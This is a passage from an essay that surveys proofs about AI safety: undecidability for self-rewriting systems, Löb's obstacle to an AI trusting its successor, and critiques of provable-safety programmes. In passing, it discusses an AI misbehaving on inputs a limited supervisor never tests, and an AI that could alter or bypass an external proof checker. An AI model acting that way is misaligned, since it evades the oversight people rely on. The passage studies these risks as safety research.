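Gumbau Mezquita also argues that the choice of a logic creates a dilemma, writing that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. But mathematicians normally state both Peano arithmetic and ZF in first-order logic. He is right that first-order axioms for arithmetic also have unintended models, such as the one containing ∞, but whatever we prove from the axioms is still true of the ordinary whole numbers. By Gödel's theorem, every system of this kind leaves some true statements without a proof, but we have no general reason to expect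 the statement that a carefully designed program is safe to be one of them.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

If an AI rewrites its own program, a proof about the current version may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita models the rewriting as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update will change whether it is safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe or staying unsafe after the update.

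For example, suppose each update adds an exclamation mark to everything a program prints. A program counts as safe if it always gives an answer and never prints "FIRE!". Delayed is safe at first because it always prints either "OK" or "FIRE". After one update, it prints "FIRE!" on some input exactly when M stops on x, so no procedure can decide for every M and x whether Delayed will still be safe.

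Hello, on the other hand, prints HELLO, then HELLO! after one update, HELLO!! after two, and so on. We can easily prove that it will never print "FIRE!", however many updates it receives. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from his theorem that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Hello is a counterexample, because its update rule meets all his conditions and its behaviour changes with every update.

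The theorem also requires that two programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically. Many realistic systems don't meet this condition, because when an AI edits its own code, the result may depend on how the code is written as well as on what it does. The theorem does not cover these systems, though the problem is probably no easier for them.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that designers can avoid the theorem's limit by restricting which changes a system may make. For instance, the system could accept only updates that come with a valid proof of safety, an approach known as proof-carrying code. A safe system could then never update itself into an unsafe one, though it would also reject some safe improvements.

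He also argues against relying on one AI to supervise another. In his view, a supervisor less capable than the AI can observe it on only a limited set of inputs, so the AI could misbehave on the others. A supervisor capable enough to avoid this would itself need supervision, and so on without end. This is a good argument against supervisors that only run tests. But a supervisor can also check proofs, which doesn't require it to be as capable as whoever wrote them. The checker con-leche, for example, could never have discovered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it accepted.

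### Systems that reason about themselves

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. They define the properties as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human can give a provably correct solution.

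In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system A judges whether programs always stop. Consider a program that runs A on itself, loops forever if A answers "always stops", and otherwise stops at once. As with Defiant, a safe A cannot answer "always stops", so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this in a few lines. A person can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under this definition.

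If A's answers are partly random, the proof needs a more elaborate program. Its input includes a record of one possible run of A, and it runs forever if A answers "always stops" in that record. This shows that a safe A has zero chance of giving the right answer about this program. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through networks.

The theorem counts an AI as safe if it makes no false claims, which is not the usual meaning of the word. An AI that correctly explained how to poison a city's water supply would be safe in this sense. The published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describe the result better.

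The person in the proof also has an advantage over A, because the person assumes that A is accurate and A does not. Another AI that made the same assumption could solve the problem just as easily. People face similar problems about themselves. For example, Alice cannot correctly assert the sentence "Alice will never correctly assert this sentence", because doing so would make it false. The sentence is therefore true, and anyone except Alice can correctly say so. The proof relies on a system's difficulty in reasoning about itself, which need not make the system less capable than people in general.

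The problem that A fails to solve has little practical importance. A declines to certify one program, which somebody wrote specifically to make A fail. A might exceed every human at medicine, engineering and mathematics and still not count as an AGI, because the definition requires an AGI to solve every problem that a person can provably solve.

Self-reference causes a more practical difficulty when an AI has to approve its own successor. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving, in a proof system S, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The AI cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of actions that the AI cannot. It could instead rely on the successor to prove those actions safe, but only if it can prove in S that whenever S proves an action safe, the action is safe. Löb's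 theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S also proves A. S would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, so a sound system cannot prove the principle that the AI needs.

The AI could require its successor to use a weaker proof system, which S may be able to prove sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before. Alternatively, the AI could analyse the successor's design in detail, as engineers did with seL4, though this requires a design that it can understand. People could also keep one fixed proof checker outside the AI and require every generation to submit its proofs to it. No AI would then have to prove the checker sound, because people have already decided to rely on it, as mathematicians rely on Lean. This works only if the AI cannot alter or bypass the checker.

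### Programmes for provable safety and their critics

Some researchers want to make proof a central part of AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and their colleagues propose combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification within the model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose requiring proofs for dangerous equipment, such as machines that make DNA.

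In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, speaking for himself and not for his employer, criticises these plans without relying on undecidability. He maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users, and thinks verification should be one of several approaches to AI safety.

He argues that nobody can usefully reason about a model's weights, because even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was much smaller than that, which supports his argument.

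However, we can sometimes prove what we need about an AI's output instead of its weights. An AI that designs circuits could submit each design with a proof that it meets the engineers' specification. The engineers could check that proof without proving anything about the AI, just as mathematicians could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude without proving anything about Claude. The guarantee would not depend on the model's size.

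The need for a model of the world is harder to avoid. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what might go wrong and why. Dickson's examples from biology support his objection.

Moving a problem can still be useful if the new version is easier. For an aircraft, engineers can test the equations of motion in flight, which is easier than checking every decision a neural network might make. The plan is much less promising for an AI that advises a government, because no model of a society is nearly as reliable.

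Another proposal is to use AI to write verified software and rely on that software instead of on generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the first half of this idea. The effort of writing proofs is also a weaker objection now that AI models can write many of them.

But he doubts that verified software can replace general AI, because conventional programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Developers who used only verified software would have to give up abilities that their competitors might keep, such as recognising cats in photographs.

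He also thinks that people will turn any sufficiently capable tool into an agent. Someone can ask the tool which action would be best, have it express the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat this in a loop. A proof that the tool answers each question correctly would not show that the robot is safe. A monitor could restrict the robot's movements, but the person who built the loop would have to install it.

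Hatfield-Dodds and the supporters of provable safety therefore agree about computability, since both accept that we can prove things about particular programs and that no procedure works for all of them. Even Alfonseca and colleagues accept that we can prove things about restricted classes of programs, but they reject such classes because they expect a restricted machine to be too limited to solve the world's hardest problems. This is a prediction about usefulness, and no theorem in their paper supports it.

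How much a restriction reduces an AI's usefulness depends on the task. Suppose a company uses an AI to speed up its data-compression software. It can require a proof that the new version gives the same results as the old one, and lose only the improvements for which the AI cannot find a proof. A company that uses an AI to negotiate contracts has no comparable standard to prove the AI's decisions against. It could prove that the AI never offers more than a fixed sum, but not that the AI negotiates fairly or well. If the company allowed only decisions that it could prove to be good, it would lose most of the AI's usefulness, while a rival that required no proofs could keep those benefits.

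A legal requirement could remove the rival's advantage, as Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would for manufacturers of DNA machines. But regulators would still have to write a specification that the machines could meet. With present knowledge, requiring proof that every sequence is harmless would effectively ban the machines.
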